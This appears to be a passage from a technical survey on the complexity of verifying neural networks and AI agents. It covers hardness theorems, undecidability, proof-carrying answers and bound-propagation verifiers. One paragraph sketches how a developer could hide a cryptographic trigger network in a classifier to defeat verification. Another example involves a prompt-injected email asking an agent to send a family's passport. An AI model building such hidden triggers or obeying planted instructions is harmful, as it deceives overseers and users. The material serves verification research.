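The networks in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, are a standard benchmark for verifiers and have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units each. The formula, which ignores constant factors, gives $50^{30}$ pieces, or about $10^{51}$. Fifty boundaries divide five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, far fewer than $50^5$, which lowers the bound for six layers to about $2 \times 10^{38}$. Checking that many pieces at a billion a second would still take more than $10^{21}$ years.

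Froese and colleagues prove that this enumeration is essentially optimal, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. For any fixed number of layers, the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. A smaller constant in the exponent remains possible, and halving the exponent would reduce $10^{51}$ to about $3 \times 10^{25}$.

A weaker hardness result can be proved under a weaker assumption. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in $d$ if $d$ affects only a multiplier in the running time, as in $2^d$ times the cube of the problem's size. Froese and colleagues show that verification isn't fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer, unless every problem in a large class called W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. Most theorists doubt this, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis would rule it out.

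The construction encodes a very large search in a few inputs. Suppose a company has five departments of 1,000 people each, and the task is to find a team with one person from each department in which everybody knows everybody else. There are $10^{15}$ possible teams, but the network has only five inputs, one per department. Each person has a number, and the output gains up to one point for each input that is close to the number of someone in its department. It gains up to one more for each pair of inputs whose sum is close to the sum for two people who know each other. The numbers are chosen so that each sum identifies a single pair of people. A suitable team scores $5 + 10 = 15$ points, and if there is none, no input scores more than 14. Each unit needs only a few nonzero weights of moderate size, so requiring weights to be sparse and small doesn't make verification easy either.

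Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input, provided the number of layers is not fixed. In their proof, successive layers extract the input's digits one at a time, and each digit represents a separate choice. The proof therefore requires an input with many digits. A 16-bit sensor has only 65,536 possible readings, so running a one-sensor controller on all of them is enough to verify any property of its behavior.

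Verification is NP-complete even when each layer has only four units. In their November 2026 proof, Bournez and colleagues build a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Two values store the tape to the left and right of the reading position as base-4 numbers that use only the digits 1 and 3. The gap between these digits lets a continuous function read the leading digit reliably. Most inputs contain other digits and don't represent a tape, so the network has to rule them out, just as $F$ has to rule out fractions. A fourth value starts at zero and rises permanently once the machine reads an invalid digit. Verification takes polynomial time for networks with one unit per layer, and the case of two units is open.

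The problem gets harder when the same network runs repeatedly, as in a controller whose outputs affect its later inputs. A verifier then has to decide whether some starting state leads to a forbidden state within $T$ steps. Bournez and colleagues show that this is NP-complete if the length of the problem statement grows in proportion to $T$. If $T$ is written in ordinary digits, so that a billion steps take ten characters, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable.

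NEXPTIME is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Some problems in the class provably take exponential time to solve, and its complete problems are at least as hard. The exponential lower bound in this case therefore doesn't depend on P differing from NP, or on any other conjecture.

### Counting the failures

The network $F$ also shows why computing an exact violation rate is hard. If the property covers only inputs made of zeros and ones, the counterexamples are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. Ten of the 16 assignments satisfy the example formula, so the violation rate is 62.5 percent if all assignments are equally likely. An algorithm that computed such rates for every network could count the solutions of every 3-SAT formula, and this counting problem is #P-complete.

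*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting a network's failing inputs is #P-complete. The proof pairs each satisfying assignment with one counterexample in the 2017 construction of Katz and colleagues. The test in that construction wrongly accepts fractional inputs, which breaks the pairing. Sälzer and Lange's test restores the pairing because it accepts only zeros and ones.

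Marzari and colleagues also describe an exact counting algorithm. It repeatedly halves the input space, using an ordinary verifier to check each part, until every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On a toy network with two inputs, each varied in steps of 0.01, it counted 8,951 unsafe combinations out of 10,201. The computation required grows so fast that the algorithm is impractical for even moderately large networks.

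Approximate counting is also hard if the error must be small relative to the true count. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) studies binarized networks, whose weights are all 1 or $-1$ and whose units have only two possible outputs. It shows that no efficient randomized algorithm can guarantee a small relative error on all such networks unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve quickly with one-sided error. A reliable estimate would reveal whether any counterexample exists, because it would be zero exactly when the true count is zero. The result does not apply to random sampling, whose error is absolute, so in practice sampling cannot distinguish a rate of $10^{-24}$ from zero.

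### Rounding and smooth units

Engineers often quantize a network, or round its numbers to a few bits, to save memory and energy. Rounding adds a small jump to every calculation, which may complicate verification even though there are fewer possible values. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a bit-vector formula, which can refer to individual bits of the output. If PSPACE is larger than NP, as most theorists expect, this problem is harder than verification with exact arithmetic.

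That result doesn't apply to a network with a fixed number format. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) attribute the PSPACE-hardness to networks with exact weights that run in a number format supplied with the problem. A width of one million bits takes only seven digits to specify, so writing down a single input can take far longer than reading the problem statement. For quantized networks with fixed precision, Alsmann and colleagues prove that finding a counterexample is NP-complete, even with bit-vector specifications. If every number has 8 bits, a counterexample is short, and running the network once confirms it.

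Many networks replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent, both of which contain the exponential function. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) show that an algorithm for exactly verifying such networks exists if and only if there is an algorithm that can decide the truth of every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and exponentials. The logician Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm for deciding these statements exists, and the question was still open in 2023.

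The obstacle disappears when the verifier may make small errors near the limit. Isac and colleagues note that the problem is then NP-complete. Bournez and colleagues prove that it remains NP-complete with only six units per layer, for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and the other common smooth functions. In practice, the problem is therefore about as hard for networks with smooth units as for ReLU networks.

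### Transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes texts of different lengths as input. If there is no limit on the length, there are infinitely many inputs to cover. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether an encoder accepts at least one text. Encoders are transformers that read a whole text and return one answer, such as whether an email is spam. A verifier has to solve problems of this kind to show, for example, that a spam filter never lets through an email that contains certain keywords.

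For idealized encoders, the problem is undecidable. These encoders compute with exact numbers, and each position in the text can attend only to the positions that score highest for it. The proof translates a tiling puzzle into an encoder that accepts exactly the texts that describe a solution. The problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits of precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length. Therefore, no verifier for such encoders can be both sound and complete, though a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" is still possible.

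Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable, because a computer can in principle try every text within the limit. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem is then NP-complete if its size grows in proportion to the limit, and NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in ordinary digits. The NP-complete version better describes a model that developers can run on its longest permitted text, because a single run confirms any counterexample.

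Using fixed-precision arithmetic has an effect similar to limiting the length. An encoder gives each word a label that depends on its position in the text. Sälzer and colleagues show that the fixed-precision problem is in NEXPTIME if these labels repeat periodically, as they commonly do in practice. With arbitrary labels, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case it takes exponential time whether or not P equals NP. These lower bounds also hold for transformers that combine an encoder with a component that generates text.

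### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

These proofs construct hard networks by translating a puzzle into weights, and trained networks could be much easier to verify. For example, verifiers have settled many specifications for the ACAS Xu networks, despite the enormous bound on the number of pieces. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis doesn't by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

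The number of unstable units is probably a better guide. A unit is unstable if it is on for some covered inputs and off for others. A unit that is always on over those inputs is linear, and one that is always off contributes nothing, so only the unstable units multiply the number of cases to check. If 20 of a network's 300 units are unstable, about a million linear programs are enough, compared with $2 \times 10^{90}$ if all 300 are. Local robustness covers only a small box around one input, so many units may be stable, and interval arithmetic can often prove this with little computation. According to Bournez and colleagues, the number of unstable units governs the performance of complete verifiers in practice, but its exact effect on the problem's complexity is still open.

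Verification would also be easier if trained networks had few linear pieces that were easy to list. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which natural assumption would guarantee this, or whether networks trained on real data would meet it. They suggest building verifiability into the training process or choosing a special architecture, such as an input-convex network, in which all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute one measure of how strongly such a network's output reacts to changes in its input, but this is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general.

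Limiting how much a network can increase the distance between inputs may also make verification easier. The Turing machine of Bournez and colleagues multiplies part of its state by 4 at each step to bring the next digit to the front. A network that never increases the distance between two inputs cannot do this. Bournez and colleagues believe repeated runs of such networks are easier to verify, but have not proved it.

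The theorems matter more directly to a developer who wants to defeat verification. A 3-SAT formula can encode the condition that two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to $N$. The matching network $G$ outputs zero except on inputs very close to an encoding of the factors. A developer could run $G$ on the same pixels as an image classifier and add its output to one of the classifier's scores. Ordinary tests would almost certainly show no change. If $N$ is the product of two large secret primes, finding an input on which $G$ changes the score means factoring $N$.

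## Impossibility theorems for general-purpose systems

Given enough time, a verifier can check every case for a network of fixed size, but no amount of time is enough for programs in general. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers only what a program does, not how its code is written, so an algorithm can still check whether the code has more than a hundred lines.

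### A proof from the halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it for all programs. Suppose one did, and call it $H$. Someone could then write a program $D$ that reads another program's code and uses $H$ to find out whether that program stops when given its own code. $D$ loops forever if $H$ outputs yes and stops if $H$ outputs no. When $D$ runs on its own code, it therefore stops exactly when $H$ outputs no, so $H$ is wrong about $D$.

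Suppose that a verifier $V$ could decide, for every controller program, whether it ever opens a valve more than nine tenths of the way. Take any program $M$ and any input $w$, and write a controller that ignores its sensors, runs $M$ on $w$, and then opens the valve fully. This controller is unsafe exactly when $M$ stops on $w$, because if $M$ runs forever, the valve never opens. $V$ could therefore decide whether any program stops on a given input, which would solve the halting problem.

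The same proof works for other properties, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) shows in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. If a program that never answers has the property, let $q$ be a program that lacks it; otherwise, let $q$ be a program that has it. The new program runs $M$ on $w$ and then behaves like $q$.

Rice's theorem implies that every verifier fails on some program, but not that any single program makes every verifier fail. Suppose a valve is safe at openings up to 0.9, and a controller can move it only through a final instruction that caps the opening at 0.9. Every such controller is safe, however complicated the rest of its code, and a verifier needs to check only the final instruction. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the theorem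 is about arbitrary systems and recommends building AI systems from parts with proven properties, which still allows infinitely many different systems.

A fixed set of axioms leaves some safe controllers without a proof of safety. An unsafe controller fails in some finite run. If every safe controller had a proof, a computer could decide whether any controller is safe by testing inputs and searching for proofs in parallel until it found a failure or a proof. No algorithm can do this for all controllers, so some safe controller must lack a proof, although stronger axioms may supply one. A developer can avoid such controllers by choosing one that has already been proved safe.

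### Memory, tools and time limits

A language model on its own is a finite function because it reads a limited stretch of text, called its context window, and computes with numbers of fixed precision. Whether Rice's theorem applies depends on the software around the model, especially on what happens to text that no longer fits in the window. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) compares several designs.

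If the software replaces older text with a summary, the system can store only a fixed amount. A verifier could in principle list all the system's states and check whether any of them leads to a forbidden word. But a window of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), with a vocabulary of 100,000, has $10^{500{,}000}$ possible contents, which is far too many to list.

Another design adds each new token to the end of the text and slides the window forward. Cui and colleagues show that such a system is as powerful as a computer whose memory is proportional to the length of its input, even with a window of two tokens. On any given input, the system eventually stops or repeats itself, so a verifier can determine whether that input leads to a forbidden word. But no algorithm can decide, for all such systems, whether there is an input of any length that does. A system of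 this kind can check whether its input is a complete record of $M$ running until it stops, and output the forbidden word if it is, so an input that leads to the forbidden word exists exactly when $M$ stops.

A system that can freely read and write a memory can carry out any algorithm, a property called Turing-completeness. A tool that runs Python programs also makes a system Turing-complete, whatever model it uses. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single finite-precision transformer can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, but that an agent built from such transformers, a memory, simple tools and a loop can simulate any Turing machine. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows that Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, connected to an external memory, can simulate a universal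 computer without any change to its weights. For a fixed system like this, it is undecidable whether given initial memory contents will eventually lead to a forbidden action.

A time limit makes these problems decidable again. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo et al., 2024) points out that an agent may run forever even if its model always stops, because the agent calls the model in a loop. A counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps fixes this. Running the agent on all $2^L$ inputs of $L$ bits then settles any property of its outputs. This can still take a prohibitive amount of computation. The paper gives $2^{80}$ steps as an example of a tractable limit, but that equals the number of combinations of readings from the five sensors. For runs of modest length, verification is coNP-complete in general, as it is for ReLU networks.

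A verifier with a time limit can also fail on programs that contain a copy of it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers a verifier that never gives a wrong answer but may answer "don't know". The paper constructs a program that runs this verifier on the program's own code to check whether the program will stop within $T$ steps. If the answer is "no", the program stops at once, and otherwise it loops forever. A "no" that came with a few steps to spare would therefore be wrong, so the verifier has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost $T$ steps. Yet anyone who knows that the verifier is never wrong can prove in a few lines that the program doesn't stop within $T$ steps.

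Panigrahy and Sharan drop the time limit and extend the result to programs that might enter harmful states. They acknowledge that these are worst cases, but suggest that a general-purpose system might call itself this way. A second verifier, or the same one with more time, can decide the time-limited example.

### Three theorems about AI safety

In 2026 three papers applied results of this kind to AI safety, and each drew conclusions that its theorems only partly support.

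Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers single behaviours. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about a million bits long. Hasan encodes an input, an output and a policy as one string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the statement that the output obeys the policy. The paper assumes that for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed share of strings obey, which guarantees that some of these strings are very complex. Its theorem states that for any sound proof system and all sufficiently large $n$, the system cannot prove

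$$P(x) \land K(x) > n$$

for any $x$.

To see why, suppose a system could prove, for $n$ equal to a billion, that no program shorter than $n$ bits prints some particular string $x$. A short program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first one that ends in such a statement, and print that statement's $x$. This program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the statement.

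This argument doesn't depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that proof systems cannot establish $K(x) > n$ for large $n$, and also requiring a proof of $P(x)$ doesn't remove that limit. Hasan nevertheless concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant behaviours above a given complexity. If a record contains a million random bits of sensor data and a valve opening of 0.5, a verifier can prove that the valve stayed within its limit of 0.9 by comparing the two numbers, without proving that the data are random. Whenever a program that always stops can check compliance, the trace of its run on a compliant behaviour is a proof of compliance. Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of $P(x)$ to each behaviour, which works only if these proofs exist.

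Gumbau Mezquita treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as Turing-complete and able to rewrite itself. Rice's theorem covers unlimited inputs. For finite hardware, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. The proof uses a statement that describes a complete run of $M$ as a grid of time steps and memory cells. Some finite grid fits the description exactly when $M$ stops.

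The theorem applies only when the choice of statements is unlimited and the structures can be of any finite size, so it does not apply to a developer with one specification and a known amount of memory. Properties of a particular program can also be proved for every size, as with the routine that sorts lists of any length.

Gumbau Mezquita notes that checking a single finite structure against a specification is decidable but PSPACE-hard in the worst case. The structure is fixed, and the hardness comes from letting the specification be any statement in a rich logical language with recursion. Gumbau Mezquita also states that some specifications take exponential time if P differs from PSPACE, but this assumption rules out only polynomial time. The difficulty of checking a simple specification, such as a limit on a valve's opening, has to be judged separately.

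The paper also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. If a rewriting rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite preserves its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. However, a system whose behaviour keeps changing can sometimes be proved safe. Suppose each new version of a controller opens the valve halfway between the previous opening and 0.9. Starting from 0.5, the openings are 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and so on, and a one-line proof shows that none exceeds the limit. This holds even if the rule would make some other safe controller unsafe, such as one that opens the valve to 0.1, because the sequence never reaches that controller.

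*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. One part of the argument combines the hardness of verifying ReLU networks with Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision are not strictly Turing-complete, so only the ReLU hardness result applies to them. To support the claim that transformers are Turing-complete, Agarwal cites papers that Cui and colleagues criticise for letting the window or the precision grow with the input. Agents with free access to memory or a Python tool can be Turing-complete without that assumption.

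The other part concerns what a verifier can learn from a limited number of tests. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The classifier counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different outputs only on inputs between them, so a tester who tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart. After $n$ tests, some untested gap is at least $1/(n+1)$ wide. If the limit for $\theta$ lies in the middle of that gap, a sound tester has to reject every aligned classifier whose threshold is in the lower half of the gap.

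Agarwal's definition, however, gives the verifier the system itself. For this classifier, a verifier could read $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05, a check that is sound, complete and fast. The argument therefore limits testing but leaves open what a verifier can do by analysing the weights. Agarwal says this barrier would survive even if P equalled NP, but a polynomial-time verifier could then read a ReLU network's weights and settle a claim about infinitely many inputs. The impossibility thus depends on the first part, which is about verifiers that must handle every network.

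Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 on a square region. Interval arithmetic proved this for sub-squares covering up to 49 percent of the region, but was inconclusive at 64 percent and above. This mainly shows how loose interval bounds are, though Agarwal treats it as confirmation of the impossibility. The hidden units define 32 lines, which divide the input plane into at most 529 pieces, so an exact verifier could settle the question with a few hundred linear programs.

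Agarwal describes three kinds of guarantee that remain achievable:

- **Slow but exact proofs.** A sound and complete verifier can handle components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers.
- **Fast proofs for a limited region.** A sound verifier can certify behaviour on a stated set of inputs. Making sure that this set covers the inputs that occur in use may be harder than the verification.
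- **Statistical assurance.** Tests can limit the probability of approving a misaligned system. The tests usually measure a substitute for alignment, such as a reward score, and nobody has a formal bound on the difference.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful behaviour that no efficient test can find.

### Proofs supplied with each answer

A user can require a system to prove each answer, and reject any answer without a valid proof, instead of verifying the system for all inputs. The system does the hard work of finding the proof, and checking it takes little computation. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models to do this, because high average accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct answer on any particular input.

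They trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its results. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. It can prove this with the equation

$$7 \times 462 - 3 \times 1071 = 21.$$

The checker confirms that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21 and that 21 divides both 462 and 1071. Any number that divides both also divides the left side of the equation, and therefore 21, so no common divisor is larger. No model, whatever its weights, can supply coefficients that pass these checks for a wrong answer. A model may still fail to prove a correct answer, in which case the user gets no answer.

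Formal proofs of other statements work similarly. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The checker compares each line with the rules once, so it always finishes. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker decides only whether the given steps are valid.

In an interactive proof, the checker sends random challenges that the prover has to answer consistently. MIT lecture slides on the work of Amit and colleagues list three requirements: an honest prover can always convince the checker of a correct answer, no prover can get a wrong answer accepted with probability above some small $\delta$, and the checker runs in polynomial time. If $\delta$ is one half, twenty independent rounds reduce the chance of accepting a wrong answer to about one in a million.

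*State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, recounts Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that such conversations exist for every problem in PSPACE. This result weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument that a supervisor must be as expressive as the AGI it audits and is therefore just as hard to verify. A simple checker can confirm a PSPACE-hard fact that it could never have worked out itself, provided that some prover can find the answers.

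*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to the actions of AI agents. In its example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family with a budget of 2,000 euros. Before each booking, payment or message, the agent must prove in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, that the action complies with the contract whatever response comes back. A program called the Airlock sets the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot prove something irrelevant instead. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof passes its check.

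If nothing has been spent yet, a booking capped at 900 euros is easy to justify because it is within the 2,000 euro limit. A further booking capped at 1,200 would have no valid proof, because the total could reach 2,100. The agent in the example also tries to book a partner hotel that lacks the required rating and to send the family's passport to an address planted in an email. The Airlock rejects both actions without needing to detect the conflict of interest or the planted instruction. Each proof covers one action, but every action must pass, so the contract holds throughout the task for any agent.

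*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) describes a way to make such evidence short and keep its details private. The method turns a policy into an expression that equals zero if the policy holds and is positive otherwise. For instance, the condition that a total $t$ equals a flight price $a$ plus a hotel price $b$ becomes $(t - a - b)^2$. The sum of two such expressions is zero only if both conditions hold, and their product is zero if at least one holds. A cryptographic proof can then show that the expression is zero without revealing the prices. The checker doesn't have to repeat the computation, but the check has a small chance of error and relies on cryptographic assumptions.

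### What such proofs cannot cover

A proof of one answer implies nothing about the next. The system may refuse to answer, or spend hours looking for a proof. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system also has to forgo safe actions whose proofs exceed the checker's limits. If acting late is dangerous, as in braking, rejecting an action for lack of a proof can cause an accident.

Proofs also rely on a description of the world. Ciliberto and colleagues list the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools among the things users must trust. If a booking tool charges fees that its description omits, the family may overspend even if every proof is valid. For judgements that no formula captures, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the two parties agree in advance on an expert, which can be a language model with a fixed prompt. The contract treats the expert's verdict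 as true without proof.

Proving which model produced an answer does not prove that the answer is safe. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to stop a provider from passing off a false output as a particular model's. If that model gives dangerous advice, a valid proof confirms only that the advice came from the model.

Checkers can contain errors too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote verified programs to check the answers of untrusted solvers. One checker passed verification although the code that reported its result could print the wrong verdict. Independent reviews and further tests uncovered this and other errors that the agents' own checks had missed. Afterwards, users no longer had to trust the solvers or the agents, but they still had to trust the specifications and some compilers, parsers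 and other tools. Software can protect a specification from tampering, but people have to judge whether it states the right requirements.

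## How a verifier proves a property of one network

Many specifications for neural networks set a limit that an output must not exceed. A verifier can prove such a property by computing an upper bound on the output and checking that the bound is within the limit. It doesn't need the output's exact maximum, which is NP-hard to compute. Verifiers differ mainly in how close their bounds come to the true maximum and how much computation they need.

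A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to work through by hand:

$$a = \max(0, x), \qquad b = \max(0,\, x - 0.5), \qquad y = a - 2b, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The output is 0 when $x$ is negative. It rises to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, where unit $b$ switches on, and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$, so the true maximum is 0.5. This maximum is easy to read off a graph, but a network with thousands of inputs can't be graphed, so a verifier has to work from the weights.

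### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. As $x$ runs from $-1$ to 1, $a$ lies between 0 and 1. The sum inside $b$ lies between $-1.5$ and 0.5, so $b$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The output is therefore at most $1 - 2 \times 0 = 1$. This bound proves a limit of 1.2, but the method returns "unknown" for a limit of 0.8.

For a whole layer, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the calculation in terms of the middle of each range, $\mu$, and half its width, $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and constants $c$ turns these into

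$$\mu' = W\mu + c, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. In the example, $y$ has the middle $0.5 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0$ and the half-width $0.5 + 2 \times 0.25 = 1$. The whole calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

The bound of 1 is loose because it combines $a = 1$ with $b = 0$. But $a$ is 1 only when $x = 1$, where $b$ is 0.5. Interval arithmetic does not track this dependence between $a$ and $b$, just as it does not track that the two terms in $x - x$ are equal.

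### Linear bounds

The triangle relaxation keeps part of the connection. Between $-1$ and 1, the graph of $a$ is a bent line, and the smallest convex region around it is a triangle with the sides

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge x, \qquad a \le \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 1).$$

In general, if a unit's sum $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the top side of its triangle is $u(z - l)/(u - l)$. For $b$, the sides are $b \ge 0$, $b \ge x - 0.5$ and $b \le \tfrac{1}{4}(x+1)$. A linear program finds that the largest value of $a - 2b$ under these six inequalities is 0.75. This occurs at $x = 0.5$, where the triangles allow $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0$, although the real $a$ is 0.5. Because 0.75 is below 0.8, this proves the limit.

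Linear programs are slow for large networks and hard to run in parallel on graphics processors. A cheaper method called CROWN, on which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build their verifier, works backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. For an upper bound, replace each unit with a positive weight by the top side of its triangle. Replace each unit with a negative weight by a line below its graph, $\alpha z$, with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
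3. The result is a weighted sum of the units one layer earlier. Repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum larger.

A pass takes about as long as the backward pass that computes gradients in training, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). In the example it gives

$$y \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x+1) - 2\alpha(x - 0.5) \;=\; 0.5 + \alpha + (0.5 - 2\alpha)\,x.$$

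With $\alpha = 0$, the bound is 1, no better than intervals. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the $x$ cancels and the bound is 0.75, the same as the linear program's. With $\alpha = 1$, it is 3. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that CROWN picks the slope by a fixed rule, while its successor α-CROWN adjusts every slope by gradient descent to tighten the bound. A common rule would pick 0 here, because the sum inside $b$ reaches further below zero than above it. Raising the slope from 0 in steps of 0.1 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.8. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so the verifier can stop at any step and remain sound. Each step requires a full extra pass, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) points out.

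The triangles depend on the range from $l$ to $u$ of each unit's sum, which the verifier has to compute first. If it could only bound $x$ between $-10$ and $10$, the triangle would allow $a$ to be as large as $5.25$ at $x = 0.5$. Wang and colleagues therefore use the same backward method to compute the ranges for hidden units, and tune those slopes too. The result can be tighter than that of a linear program with fixed ranges.

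### Splitting into cases

No choice of slopes brings the bound below 0.75, so to prove a limit of 0.6, the verifier can split the problem at $x = 0$, where $a$ switches on. For negative $x$, both units are off and $y$ is 0. For nonnegative $x$, $a$ equals $x$ exactly and only $b$ is still undecided. The inequalities $b \ge 0$ and $b \ge x - 0.5$ then give $y \le 0.5$. Both halves satisfy the limit of 0.6, which completes the proof.

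Branch and bound applies this step repeatedly. The verifier computes a bound and stops if it is within the limit. Otherwise it picks an undecided unit and creates one branch with the unit on and another with it off. It bounds each branch and splits again wherever the bound is still too high. Once every unit in a branch is fixed on or off, the network is linear there and the verifier can compute the exact maximum.

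If no branch can be closed early, each undecided unit doubles the number of branches, so $k$ undecided units produce $2^k$ branches. The number a verifier needs depends on how soon its bounds fall within the limit, so a tighter limit requires more work on the same network.

With interval bounds, cutting the range of $x$ at 0.6 and 0.8 gives three pieces with upper bounds of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which is enough to prove a limit of 0.6. Proving a limit of 0.51 takes at least six pieces, and 0.501 takes at least nine. No finite number of pieces proves a limit of exactly 0.5, because some piece always starts at or below $x = 0.5$ and ends above it, and the interval bound on that piece does not account for $b$.

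Computing bounds faster lets a verifier handle only a few more undecided units in the worst case, because each one doubles the number of branches. On 100 robustness questions about one image classifier, Wang and colleagues compare their method with an older verifier that solves a linear program in every branch. The older verifier examined about 1,000 branches per question and took 39 minutes on average, while theirs examined 208,000 in two minutes. That is roughly 4,000 times as many branches per second, which in the worst case is enough for only twelve more undecided units, since $2^{12}$ is 4,096. The number of branches also depends on which unit the verifier splits. Trying several candidate splits and keeping the one that most improves the bound reduced the average from 510,000 branches to 208,000.

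Declaring a unit on or off also restricts the inputs, and plain CROWN ignores that restriction. Wang and colleagues include it through a multiplier $\beta$, which may be any number from zero up. Suppose a branch requires $x_1 \ge x_2$, both inputs lie between $-1$ and 1, and the verifier needs an upper bound on $2x_2 - x_1$. Without the requirement, the bound is 3. Inside the branch, $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ is never negative, so any upper bound on

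$$2x_2 - x_1 + \beta(x_1 - x_2)$$

also holds for $2x_2 - x_1$. With $\beta = 1$ the expression is simply $x_2$, and the bound drops to 1. As with $\alpha$, gradient steps find a good value, and every permitted value is sound.

The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect branches that contain no inputs. In the example, $a$ is off only when $x \le 0$ and $b$ is on only when $x \ge 0.5$, so the branch with $a$ off and $b$ on is empty. The formula for that branch is $y = 1 - 2x$, which is at most 3 over the full range. Adding $\beta(0 - x)$ and $\beta(x - 0.5)$ changes the bound to $3 - 0.5\beta$, which decreases without limit as $\beta$ grows, so the verifier can discard the branch. Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete. With plain CROWN it is not complete, because it can miss empty branches.

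Mixed-integer programming describes all the cases at once. Each undecided unit gets a switch $s$ that must be 0 or 1. For $a$, the conditions are

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge x, \qquad a \le s, \qquad a \le x + 1 - s.$$

With $s = 1$ the four conditions force $a = x$, and with $s = 0$ they force $a = 0$. If $s$ could take fractional values, they would describe exactly the triangle. A general-purpose solver then searches over the switches using its own branch and bound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines the methods above, uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with ranges computed by α-CROWN.

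### Searching for counterexamples

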